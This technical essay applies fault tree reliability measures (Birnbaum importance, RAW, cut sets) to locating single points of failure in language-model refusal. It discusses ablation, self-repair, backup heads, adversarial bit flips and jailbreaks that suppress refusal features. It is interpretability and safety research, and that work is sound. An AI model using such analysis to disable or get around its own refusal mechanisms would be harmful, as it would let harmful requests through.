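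It still involves a threshold within each response, since a model either refuses or doesn't. Suppose a model refuses when a total score is above zero, and four components each add 1 to the score. If everything else subtracts 1 for a blatantly harmful request, the total is 3, and the model still refuses after losing any two of the four. If everything else subtracts 3.5 for a carefully disguised request, the total is 0.5, and each of the four is a single point of failure. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that yes-or-no scores can make important components look irrelevant, or give all the credit to the one that happens to push the total across the threshold. For exploration, they prefer a continuous score, such as the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens.

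The example also shows why the definition of the top event should include the set of prompts. In *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the vulnerability of a network's components to hardware faults varied with the input. They cut the computing overhead of protection by 42% on average by predicting which inputs and components were critical at a given moment. A ranking of components for refusal could likewise differ between blatant and disguised requests, and an average over both could hide a component that is critical only for the disguised ones.

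### Where a failure probability could come from

Features, neurons and heads do not wear out, so their failure probability $X$ cannot be based on wear. It could instead be based on how often a feature is inactive when it should be active. Engineers similarly quote some failure rates per demand, meaning per occasion when a component is called on to work. For a feature that represents harm, a harmful request is such a demand, so $X$ could be the share of harmful requests on which the feature stays inactive. Inactivity on harmless requests would not count.

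That share is easy to measure, but using it violates the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose a feature is inactive on 10 of 100 harmful requests, and the model answers 6 of those 10 and 2 of the other 90. The attack success rate is 60% when the feature is inactive and about 2% when it is active, which makes the feature look very important. But those 10 requests may have been disguised in a way that the rest of the model also failed to detect. If so, switching the feature off for all 100 requests might hardly change how many the model answers.

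In a fault tree this difference does not arise. Basgöze and colleagues write Birnbaum importance as a difference of two conditional probabilities, which is correct because basic events are independent of everything except what they cause. For a neural network, Sun and colleagues use a difference of the same form but with forced values,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid do(x=1)\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid do(x=0)\,],$$

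where $do$ means that the experimenter sets the value of $x$ instead of waiting for it to occur. An analyst could measure $R_1$ and $R_0$ in this way and take $X$ from observation. However, the formula $R = X R_1 + (1-X) R_0$ would then not necessarily give the attack success rate that the model really has, and measures that rely on it, such as FV, would lose their meaning as shares of the risk.

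Hardware faults have a real failure rate, because radiation and ageing chips flip bits. If every bit is equally likely to flip, components of equal size have equal failure probabilities, and all the measures rank them in the same order as Birnbaum importance. Larger components fail more often. *TreeFI* (2026), a method for estimating the effects of such faults, notes that they may corrupt several bits at once and be correlated in space and time, so independence is again doubtful. The rate is also irrelevant to most worries about refusal, which concern models running on working hardware.

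Later changes to the model could be a more relevant source. Developers fine-tune models on new data and compress them by removing weights or storing them less precisely. An analyst could fine-tune many copies of a model and define $X$ as the share of copies in which a given feature no longer does its job. No published study appears to have done this. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) studies a related problem, random hardware faults in models that have already lost weights, but does not treat the loss of weights as the failure. Any estimate would depend on the fine-tuning data. One training run also changes many components together, so their failures would again not be independent.

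Unlike all these sources, an adversary chooses what fails. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* cites a case in which deliberate bit flips reduced a network's accuracy by up to 99%. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, a single random flip cut language models' accuracy by at most about five percentage points. This comparison is rough because the networks and numbers of flips differ. But in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025) also found, within single networks, that flips in the weights that contributed most to the output did far more damage than flips in random weights.

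When an adversary is trying to cause a failure, the effort required matters more than the probability. The size of the smallest cut set is a simple measure of effort, but it may overstate the effort needed because one jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusal) can suppress several features at once.

For ordinary use, the share of harmful requests on which a feature stays inactive seems the most sensible of the four. But an FV computed from it would not cover failures caused by fine-tuning or attacks, so anyone who reports an FV for a model component should state which kind of failure it refers to.

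### Measures that work without a failure probability

An analyst can compute some measures without $X$ by evaluating them at the working state, in which every other component works normally. Birnbaum importance is then the attack success rate with the component ablated minus the rate with the model intact, and two runs over the same requests are enough to estimate it.

The table shows how each measure changes with a component's assumed failure probability, for a hypothetical model that answers 2% of harmful requests when intact and 40% when that component is ablated.

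| Measure | $X = 0$ | $X = 0.001$ | $X = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| RAW | 20 | 19.6 | 6.9 |
| FV, as $aX/R$ | 0 | 0.019 | 0.66 |
| RRW | 1 | 1.02 | 2.9 |

Birnbaum importance stays the same whatever the value of $X$. RAW at $X = 0$ is the ratio of the two attack success rates, so it is usable unless the intact model refuses everything, which makes the denominator zero. FV is 0 and RRW is 1 for every component at $X = 0$, so neither gives a ranking. At other values of $X$, the component accounts for between 2% and 66% of the risk, and nobody knows which value of $X$ is correct.

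Beeson and Andrews (2003), in *Importance Measures for Non-Coherent-System Analysis*, consider importance measures that don't use probabilities useful early in a design, when failure data are scarce, but generally prefer measures that do. One reason is that a measure calculated only for the state where every part works can miss the importance of redundant parts. If a system needs any two of its three parts, losing one changes nothing while the other two work, so every part has a Birnbaum importance of zero in that state.

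Away from the working state, the ranking depends on the reliabilities at which the analyst evaluates it. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) points out that the Birnbaum ranking in this two-out-of-three system reverses when the parts' reliabilities pass one half. If the parts work with probabilities 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, their importances are 0.26, 0.34 and 0.38, so the most reliable part ranks first. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the importances are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.26, so the least reliable part ranks first.

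### Ranking neurons by hardware faults

Engineers who want to protect chips apply these ideas to neural networks most literally. Full protection takes a lot of extra computation because the standard method computes everything three times and takes a majority vote. They therefore rank the parts of a network and protect only the most vulnerable.

Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fault Resilience of QNNs by Selective Neuron Splitting*, rank neurons by the probability that a bit flip in the neuron's output changes the network's answer. For each neuron and input, they find the smallest increase and decrease in the neuron's output that would change the answer, then work out which of the output's eight bits could cause a change that large. They compare each answer with the network's own fault-free answer, even if that answer is wrong. Without a fault the two always agree,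 so $R_0$ is zero and their "neuron vulnerability factor" equals Birnbaum importance at the working state, with a random bit flip as the failed state.

The study tested three small image classifiers. Its protection method splits a vulnerable neuron into two halves and combines their results to mask many faults.

| | Seven-layer network | LeNet-5 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2,816 | 4,684 | 103,168 |
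| Share with a factor of at least 10% | 49% | 35% | 15% |
| Share with a factor of at least 20% | 17.9% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy loss after protecting the neurons at 20% or more | 4.86% | 3.88% | 1.56% |
| Loss without protection, as a multiple of this | 2.14 | 3.38 | 3.36 |

No neuron in any of the networks had a factor of 50% or more, so none was a single point of failure across the whole set of inputs. Vulnerability was much more concentrated in AlexNet than in the seven-layer network.

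However, the reported benefit of protecting neurons in AlexNet is hard to reconcile with the factors. Ahmadilivani and colleagues report that protecting 0.6% of the neurons nearly halved the number of faults that changed the answer. If faults are spread evenly across neurons, faults in this 0.6% can make at most 0.3% of all runs go wrong, because each factor is below 50%. The paper's full list of factors implies that at least 3.3% of all runs go wrong, so protection should have prevented less than a tenth of these failures. Either the faults in the test were not spread evenly or the factors are inaccurate, so the ranking is better evidence that the method can be applied than that it finds the right neurons.

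*HarDNN* (2020) ranks feature maps, which are larger components of image networks, and reports a tenfold improvement in one network's resilience for 30% more computation. The relative vulnerability of the feature maps was similar under three kinds of error. This is encouraging, given how much the choice of ablation affected the ranking in GPT-2 small.

Studies of language models do not yet show a consistent pattern in which layers are most vulnerable to faults. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy was stable when faults hit early and middle layers, where later layers could partly correct them, and fell when faults hit the last three or four. The weakest point they tested was the step in the final layer that writes the neurons' combined output back to the residual stream. One bit flip there reduced accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 82–85% to 72–77%. But *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability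 to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), which injected 5,000 faults per model, found that the most vulnerable layers of GPT2-large were scattered across about the first three quarters of the model. It also found that the first layer of Llama 3.2 was more sensitive in larger versions of the model. Both studies measured errors in general, and neither tested refusal.

### Components whose removal strengthens refusal

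Everything so far has treated the loss of a component as harmless at best. Andrews and Beeson (2003), in *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems*, define a coherent system by two conditions. Each component must matter in at least one state of the others, and a further failure must never improve the state of the system. If $\phi$ is 1 when the top event occurs and 0 when it does not, the second condition is

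$$\phi(\text{component failed, others in state } s) \;\ge\; \phi(\text{component working, others in state } s)$$

for every component and every state $s$.

Language models break this condition. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently make a model worse at a task, so disrupting them improves its performance. A circuit that includes half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can then seem to recover all of the model's performance, or more. They call this an unsolved problem. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports such a case, with a median score well above 100%.

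For refusal, a component breaks coherence if ablating it makes the model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered. Minimal cut sets then can't fully describe the system, because the top event may require some components to work. Engineers instead use prime implicants, the minimal combinations of failed and working components that cause the top event. Results about circuits that assume monotonicity are also no longer guaranteed to hold.

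Non-coherence can also make Birnbaum importance misleadingly small. Let $f$ be the probability that the other components are in a state where the top event occurs only if this component has failed, $r$ the probability that it occurs only if this component works, and $c$ the probability that it occurs either way. The risk is

$$R = Xf + (1-X)\,r + c ,$$

so $R_1 = f + c$ and $R_0 = r + c$, and the usual difference $R_1 - R_0$ equals $f - r$. The two effects cancel. Andrews and Beeson calculate $f$ and $r$ separately, call them failure criticality and repair criticality, and add them. The sum is the probability that the component's state decides the outcome, which is how Birnbaum originally defined importance.

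Suppose a model answers 8 of 100 harmful requests. With one component ablated, it refuses 5 of those 8 but answers 6 new ones, for a total of 9. Then $f = 0.06$ and $r = 0.05$, so the usual Birnbaum importance is 0.01 and the extended one is 0.11. The total rises by only one, so the analyst has to compare the responses request by request to see that 11 of them changed. If the model chooses its words partly at random, some requests will switch between refusal and answer even without an ablation, and the analyst needs repeated runs of the intact model to see how many.

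Beeson and Andrews extended FV and criticality importance in the same way, with one score for when a component fails and another for when it works. The separate scores matter because the two cases need different responses. In an example from the earlier paper, a gas detection system has sensors, a control unit, an alarm for the operator and two relays, one to shut down the process and one to cut the power. The top event is that the alarm sounds but neither relay works. The relays can contribute to this event only by failing, and the control unit and alarm can contribute only by working.

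Andrews and Beeson recommend making the relays more reliable, rather than making the alarm less reliable. They advise repairing the alarm only when doing so would not complete the dangerous combination. Similar care is needed with a component whose ablation strengthens refusal. It may help the model interpret harmless requests, so deleting it could cause failures that a test of refusal would not detect.

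## Removing one component at a time

The most direct way to look for a single point of failure is to ablate each component in turn and count how many more harmful requests the model answers. This estimates Birnbaum importance and RAW at the working state. Testing every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs over the requests, plus one run of the intact model. But a component scores zero on this test if another can fully replace it, and experiments since 2022 have shown that language models often compensate at least partly for lost components.

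### Ablation and restoration

Researchers can also run the test in reverse. They start from a run in which the behaviour has disappeared, usually because the model is reading a different prompt, then restore one component's normal activity and check whether the behaviour returns. This shows which components are enough to bring the behaviour back, whereas ablation shows which are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda, who call ablation noising and restoration denoising, stress that neither result implies the other.

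They consider a component C that produces the behaviour and takes input from two others, A and B. If C needs both inputs, ablating either A or B breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one of them doesn't bring it back because the other is still disrupted. If C needs only one input, ablating either A or B changes nothing while the other still works, and restoring either one brings the behaviour back. Both tests identify C in both cases, but ablation alone misses A and B when C needs only one input, and restoration alone misses them when C needs both.

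The formula for Birnbaum importance gives the same result. Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the failure probabilities of A and B, and assume that C always works. The risk of losing the behaviour, and A's importance, are

$$R = 1-(1-X_A)(1-X_B), \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial X_A} = 1 - X_B \qquad \text{(both needed)},$$

$$R = X_A X_B, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial X_A} = X_B \qquad \text{(either enough)}.$$

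Ablating A alone and restoring A alone both measure A's importance, but at opposite extremes of $X_B$. Ablation measures it at $X_B = 0$, where B certainly works, and gives 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Restoration measures it at $X_B = 1$, where B has certainly failed, and gives 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Some components matter only when some, but not all, of the others have failed. In a two-out-of-three system, which works if at least two of its three components work, ablating one component of the intact system changes nothing, and neither does restoring one when all three are ablated. If each component fails independently with probability $X$, each has a Birnbaum importance of $2X(1-X)$, which is zero at $X = 0$ and $X = 1$ and positive in between.

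A component that passes the restoration test may also only be carrying forward what earlier components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Ablating either one breaks the completion. Restoring the head alone does nothing, but restoring the neuron alone is enough, because its normal activation already reflects the head's output. In a fault tree, by contrast, the only path set would include both components.

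The results of both tests also depend on how the two prompts differ. If researchers swap activations between a sentence about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's, they will find components that distinguish the two leaders, but not components that represent "the answer is a country", since those are equally active in both runs. Similarly, swapping activations between a harmful request and a harmless one would miss any component that is necessary for refusal but behaves the same on both.

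### Opposite names for the same redundancy

Circuit researchers and fault tree engineers use AND and OR in opposite senses. When either of two components can do a job, circuit researchers draw an OR gate, because their diagrams show how a behaviour succeeds. Engineers draw an AND gate for the same pair, because a fault tree shows how the behaviour fails, which happens only if both components fail.

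| | Both components needed | Either component enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gate in the circuit literature | AND | OR |
| Gate in a fault tree | OR | AND |
| Minimal cut sets | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |
| Minimal path sets | {A, B} | {A} and {B} |
| Effect of ablating A alone | behaviour lost | no change |
| Effect of restoring A alone | no change | behaviour returns |

Copying an OR gate from a published circuit directly into a fault tree turns a redundant pair into two single points of failure. Gates below keep their circuit names unless otherwise noted.

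### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

Components of a transformer add their outputs to a shared stream, so many of them neither depend on each other nor replace each other. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, therefore define a third type of gate, the ADDER, in which each input contributes its own share. They illustrate the three types with a toy transformer. In the AND and OR versions, two heads each output 1, and the receiving component computes one of these functions of their sum $x$:

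$$\text{AND: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad \text{OR: } 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x).$$

With both heads on, $x = 2$ and the AND and OR functions both give 1. With one head off, AND gives 0 and OR still gives 1. In the ADDER version, the heads output 1 and 1.5 and the receiver passes on their sum, so the result is 2.5 with both heads on, 1.5 without the first head, and 1 without the second.

An ADDER gate's counterpart in a fault tree depends on how large a total the analyst decides the behaviour needs. If the total must be at least 2, each head is a single point of failure. If it must be at least 1, either head is enough on its own. If it must be at least 1.2, the second head is a single point of failure and the first makes no difference.

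Chen and colleagues show that ablation recovers all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, and restoration all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates. Ablation can recover part of an OR gate if the search is cumulative, meaning that each component stays off once its removal has done no harm. The first input of the OR gate then looks dispensable, and the last one looks essential because the others have already gone. Which one ends up in the circuit depends on the order of the search. (Estimates from gradients miss OR gates altogether.)

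This makes the results of such searches partly arbitrary. Chen and colleagues ran each search on GPT-2 small with 30 random seeds and counted how many connections differed between the resulting circuits. On one task, with circuits of 1,000 connections, two runs of a cumulative search differed by an average of about 22 more connections when the search used ablation alone than when it combined ablation and restoration. For a method that learns which connections to keep, the gap was about 90.

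The researchers classified real connections by comparing the results of ablation and restoration. A connection that only ablation found counts as AND, one that only restoration found as OR, and one that both found as ADDER. They then removed one or two connections into the same component at random, 30 times for each receiving component, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. For AND gates, removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

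These results match the definitions, but the definitions guaranteed part of the match. A connection enters the OR group because ablation missed it, so removing it alone should have little effect. Comparing one removal with two gives better evidence. The labels also depend on how many connections each test keeps. If the ablation search keeps many more than the restoration search, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues keep the numbers equal, which is reasonable but still an assumption.

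They also asked what kinds of components the gates join, using the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues mapped in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The circuit completes sentences like the one Li and Janson used, except that here John gives a drink to Mary. It has 26 heads in seven classes. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer later heads away from that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

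The OR gates almost always joined heads of the same class, such as several induction heads (which continue repeated patterns) feeding one head that steers the output away from "John". The AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. An engineer would expect this, since a pump can replace another pump but not a valve. This pattern comes from one task in a small model, so it is more a guide to where backups might be than a rule. Chen and colleagues also found that ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the other two types. This favours single ablation, which detects additive contributions as long as the score is continuous.

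### Backup heads and the hydra effect

A fixed OR gate is the simplest form of redundancy, because both inputs are always present. Wang and colleagues found a less obvious form when they checked whether their circuit was complete. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averaged 3.56. When they ablated all the name mover heads at once, the difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads do most of the copying in a normal run.

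Other heads had started to copy the name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the strongest effect on the output and called them backup name movers. In normal runs, four already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two copied "John", the wrong answer. An analyst could hardly have identified all eight as backups from normal runs alone.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the compensation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation in *The Hydra Effect* by finding similar compensation in a model with seven billion weights trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds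 to the score of the most likely next token. The total effect is the change in that score when researchers ablate the layer and let everything after it respond.

McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more, which they named the hydra effect. Feed-forward blocks near the end of the model, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

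Ablating a whole layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test with single heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score of the correct next token and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5) = 0.3$.

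Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the other components overcompensated, so the model gave the correct token a higher score without the head. The components that compensated also varied. For one head in a small model, Rushing and Nanda took the tokens where self-repair was strongest and listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of these lists, so this head has no single backup that an analyst could enter in a fault tree, as they could a standby pump in a plant.

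### Spares, brakes and rescaling

The word "self-repair" suggests a spare part taking over, but at least two other mechanisms produce the same measurement. One of them is simple arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that reflects the stream's overall size. Ablating a useful head tends to shrink the stream, so the divisor falls to some smaller $S'$ and all the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda derive

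$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets about 30% of a typical head's contribution, but they treat that figure as a rough indication.

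The type of ablation matters here too, so some self-repair is a product of the experiment. For one head that Rushing and Nanda chose because it shows the effect clearly, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tested tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

In the other mechanism, a later component stops cancelling the output of the ablated one. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds some amount to a score and a later one that cancels 70% of it. If researchers ablate the first, the second has nothing left to cancel, so the score falls by only 30% of the amount. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that cancellation is common in larger models even without ablation. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, and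 the size of the reversal depended on how strongly the previous layer had written it. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions but still has backup heads, so this pattern cannot explain all self-repair.

The difference between a spare and a brake matters for a fault tree. Take a head that adds 1 to a score. A spare adds nothing in a normal run and 0.7 once the head has gone. A brake subtracts 0.7 in a normal run and nothing once the head has gone. Ignoring rescaling, the score changes as follows:

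| Ablated | With a spare | With a brake |
|---|---|---|
| The head | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| The other component | 0 | +0.7 |
| Both | −1.0 | −0.3 |

Ablating the head lowers the score by 0.3 whether the other component is a spare or a brake. If it is a spare, the score depends on the pair by more than 0.3. If it is a brake, 0.3 is the head's full contribution, and the direct effect of 1 overstates it. A brake also makes the system non-coherent, because removing it raises the score.

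Evidence on which mechanism dominates is mixed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like self-repair is the release of opposition that was there all along. They asked four models, each with seven to nine billion weights, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of ablating these neurons outright, they varied the strength $\lambda$ of the true-or-false signal in them, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal of the opposite answer). They then measured how much each later unit supported the verdict, and fitted a line,

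$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

The responses were closer to straight lines than to the pattern expected of a component that switches on only after a failure, which should stay flat until the signal drops past some level. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, so the unit supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped, and seven followed the same kind of line, all with negative slopes.

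This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for one kind of question with a one-word answer, but weaker evidence against spares. Ahmad and colleagues report that some of the later units opposed the verdict in the intact model, while others had no effect on it. A unit with no effect in the intact model and a negative slope starts to support the verdict as the signal fades, which makes it a spare in a fault tree, no matter how gradually it starts.

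Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the mechanisms side by side, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. They ablated the ten heads of GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name. The rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, all other heads and feed-forward blocks supplied 0.51, and rescaling supplied most of the remaining 0.14. The 0.51 is a net figure that could include other components suppressing the name less, so it is uncertain how much came from components that took over the ablated heads' work.

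### Standby equipment

Engineers model spares with dynamic fault trees. In an ordinary fault tree, the top event depends only on which components have failed. A dynamic fault tree adds gates that also depend on order and timing, including a spare gate, where a second component starts when the first one fails. A hot spare runs all the time and wears out as fast as the main component. A cold spare is off and cannot fail until it starts. A warm spare can fail before it starts, but it wears out more slowly than the main component until then.

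The distinction changes the numbers. Suppose two identical pumps each fail at a constant rate $\rho$ while running, and the switch between them never fails. The probability that both have failed by time $t$ is

$$\left(1-e^{-\rho t}\right)^2 \ \text{(hot)}, \qquad 1-e^{-\rho t}(1+\rho t) \ \text{(cold)}.$$

At $\rho t = 0.1$ these are 0.0091 and 0.0047, so keeping the second pump off roughly halves the risk. This benefit has no counterpart in a language model, because attention heads do not wear out with use.

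The order of failures also matters less in a model. Within one pass, information flows from earlier layers to later ones, so a later head can respond to the loss of an earlier one, but not the reverse. However, the output depends only on the text and the set of ablated components, not on which component the researcher switched off first. An ordinary AND gate in a fault tree is therefore enough to represent a head and a full backup.

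The more useful part of the comparison is the switch, which detects that a plant's main pump has stopped and starts the spare. If the switch fails, the spare is useless. Rushing and Nanda discuss the hypothesis that models have a similar mechanism, in which an early component writes a signal that a job needs doing, and the first head able to do the job responds and marks it as done. If researchers ablated that head, the job would not be marked as done, and a later head would respond to the signal.

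In support, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. Both groups evidently respond to the same signal. The components that write this signal would be natural candidates for single points of failure, since without them neither the main heads nor the backups would copy names. Rushing and Nanda also remark, without a systematic test, that some basic heads, such as those that copy information from the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

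Backup heads also differ from standby pumps in that they do other work. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even when the model is intact. A developer who removed them because they looked idle on one task could damage the model's performance on another.

### How much of the damage still shows

Researchers usually defend single ablation by pointing out that self-repair is incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if the rest of the model restores 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% is still fairly large. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a substantial underestimate seldom changes which ones look important. They accept that it can misclassify borderline components.

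Gupta and colleagues tested this defence in their main experiment, using six Pythia models that differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they ablated enough name-retrieving heads to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits, then measured how far the logit difference fell on 2,000 new prompts. In a further run, they held the main backup heads and two suppressing heads at their normal outputs, so that these outputs could not change in response to the ablation.

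| Model size (weights) | Contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share of loss that showed | Fall with responses held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | none | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | none | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | none | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% | 1.02 |

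The defence fails for the three smaller models. Removing the heads that retrieve the answer slightly improved the result, so ranking heads by ablation would have made them look harmless or even harmful. This matters for interpretability research because much of it uses models of this size or smaller. In the three larger models, more than half of the loss showed up in the result.

Part of the difference comes from brakes. In a separate comparison that removed 0.5 logits, weaker suppression offset about 73% of the loss in the smallest model and about 10% in the largest. The smallest model had more suppression to release, equal to about 25% of its normal logit difference, against 5% in the largest. By the argument above, recovery that happens because a brake weakens is not hidden redundancy. The run with responses held cannot separate the two cases, because the score falls both when a brake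 stays at full strength after its target is gone and when a spare cannot take over.

It is still unclear whether self-repair weakens as models grow. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% compensation in a model with seven billion weights, while the Pythia model of nearly the same size compensated for only 32%. The first experiment ablated whole layers on factual questions and the second ablated selected heads on a sentence about names, so the gap may come from the experiments rather than the models. However, Gupta and colleagues saw a similar weakening with size in a second model family, OPT.

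The effect also occurs with compression, a kind of damage that deployed models actually undergo. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in the smallest Pythia model at very low precision, deliberately using a poor method. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54, so most of the loss did not show up in the output.

The claim that rankings survive also depends on self-repair being reasonably even across heads. Suppose one head contributes 1.0 and the rest of the model restores 95% of it, while another contributes 0.2 and none of it is restored. Ablation gives them scores of 0.05 and 0.2, so the head that contributes less ranks first. Rushing and Nanda's own results show that self-repair is far from even.

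Because refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, partial self-repair can also completely hide a component's effect on it. Suppose again that a model refuses whenever a total score is above zero. For a certain request the total is 1, with one component contributing 2 and the rest contributing −1. Without self-repair, ablating that component would lower the total to −1 and the model would answer. If self-repair makes up for 70% of the loss, the total falls only to 0.4 and the model still refuses, so the ablation has no effect on the attack success rate for that request.

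That zero is correct if the goal is only to find single points of failure. An engineer would likewise give a low RAW to a pump with a working spare, because the pump is not a single point of failure. But the zero doesn't show that the component does little or can be removed safely, since removing it leaves the model relying on its backup. Measuring the effect of a further failure requires removing several components at once.

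If compensation varies as much between harmful requests as Rushing and Nanda found between tokens, a component could be redundant on most requests and a single point of failure on a few. None of these self-repair studies measured refusal, so the extent of the problem there is unknown. A first check would be to compare each component's direct effect on a continuous refusal score with the effect of ablating it, as McGrath and colleagues did for facts. If the direct effect is large and the ablation effect is small, either later components replace the lost contribution, later components that normally counteract it do so less, or rescaling makes up some of the difference. Ablating the component together with the later ones that respond would help to show which.

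## Estimating dependence from gradients

Testing components one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each, which becomes a problem when the components are small. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat each neuron at each token as a separate component in *AtP*, so a single prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, 2.7 billion components to ablate.

Gradients avoid most of this computation. When developers train a network, they run it forwards to get an output and then backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter the result. The backward pass also gives the derivative of the output with respect to every activation. Researchers can therefore use two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate, for every component, the effect of replacing its output on one prompt with its output on another.

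### A straight-line estimate of ablation

Let $M(a)$ be some score of the model's output, as a function of one component's activation $a$. Ablation replaces $a$ with another value $a'$. Writing $\delta = a' - a$, the true effect and its Taylor expansion are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \dots ,$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of $M$. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, keeps only the first term:

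$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta .$$

For zero ablation, $\delta = -a$, so the estimate is minus the activation times its gradient. Researchers who shrink networks by deleting neurons already used the size of this product, often calling it the Taylor score. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) extended the method from components to the connections between them.

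The score has to vary smoothly for its gradient to be useful. The attack success rate counts yes-or-no outcomes, so a tiny change in an activation almost never alters it, and its gradient is useless. For refusal, *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a margin calculated from the model's next-token scores at the end of the prompt.

### Two kinds of derivative

Birnbaum importance is also a derivative, and it exactly equals the effect of complete failure because the risk is linear in each failure probability. But a network's output is generally not linear in its activations.

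Suppose two components have activations $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, and the model refuses with probability

$$y = \mathrm{sigmoid}(4a + 4b - 4), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

With both components on, $y = \mathrm{sigmoid}(4) = 0.98$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $4y(1-y) = 0.07$, so attribution patching predicts that removing $a$ lowers the probability by 0.07. Removing $a$ actually lowers it to $\mathrm{sigmoid}(0) = 0.50$, a drop of 0.48, which is nearly seven times as large. The estimate is too small because the curve is almost flat near its top, which is called saturation, and the gradient there does not reflect the steeper slope lower down.

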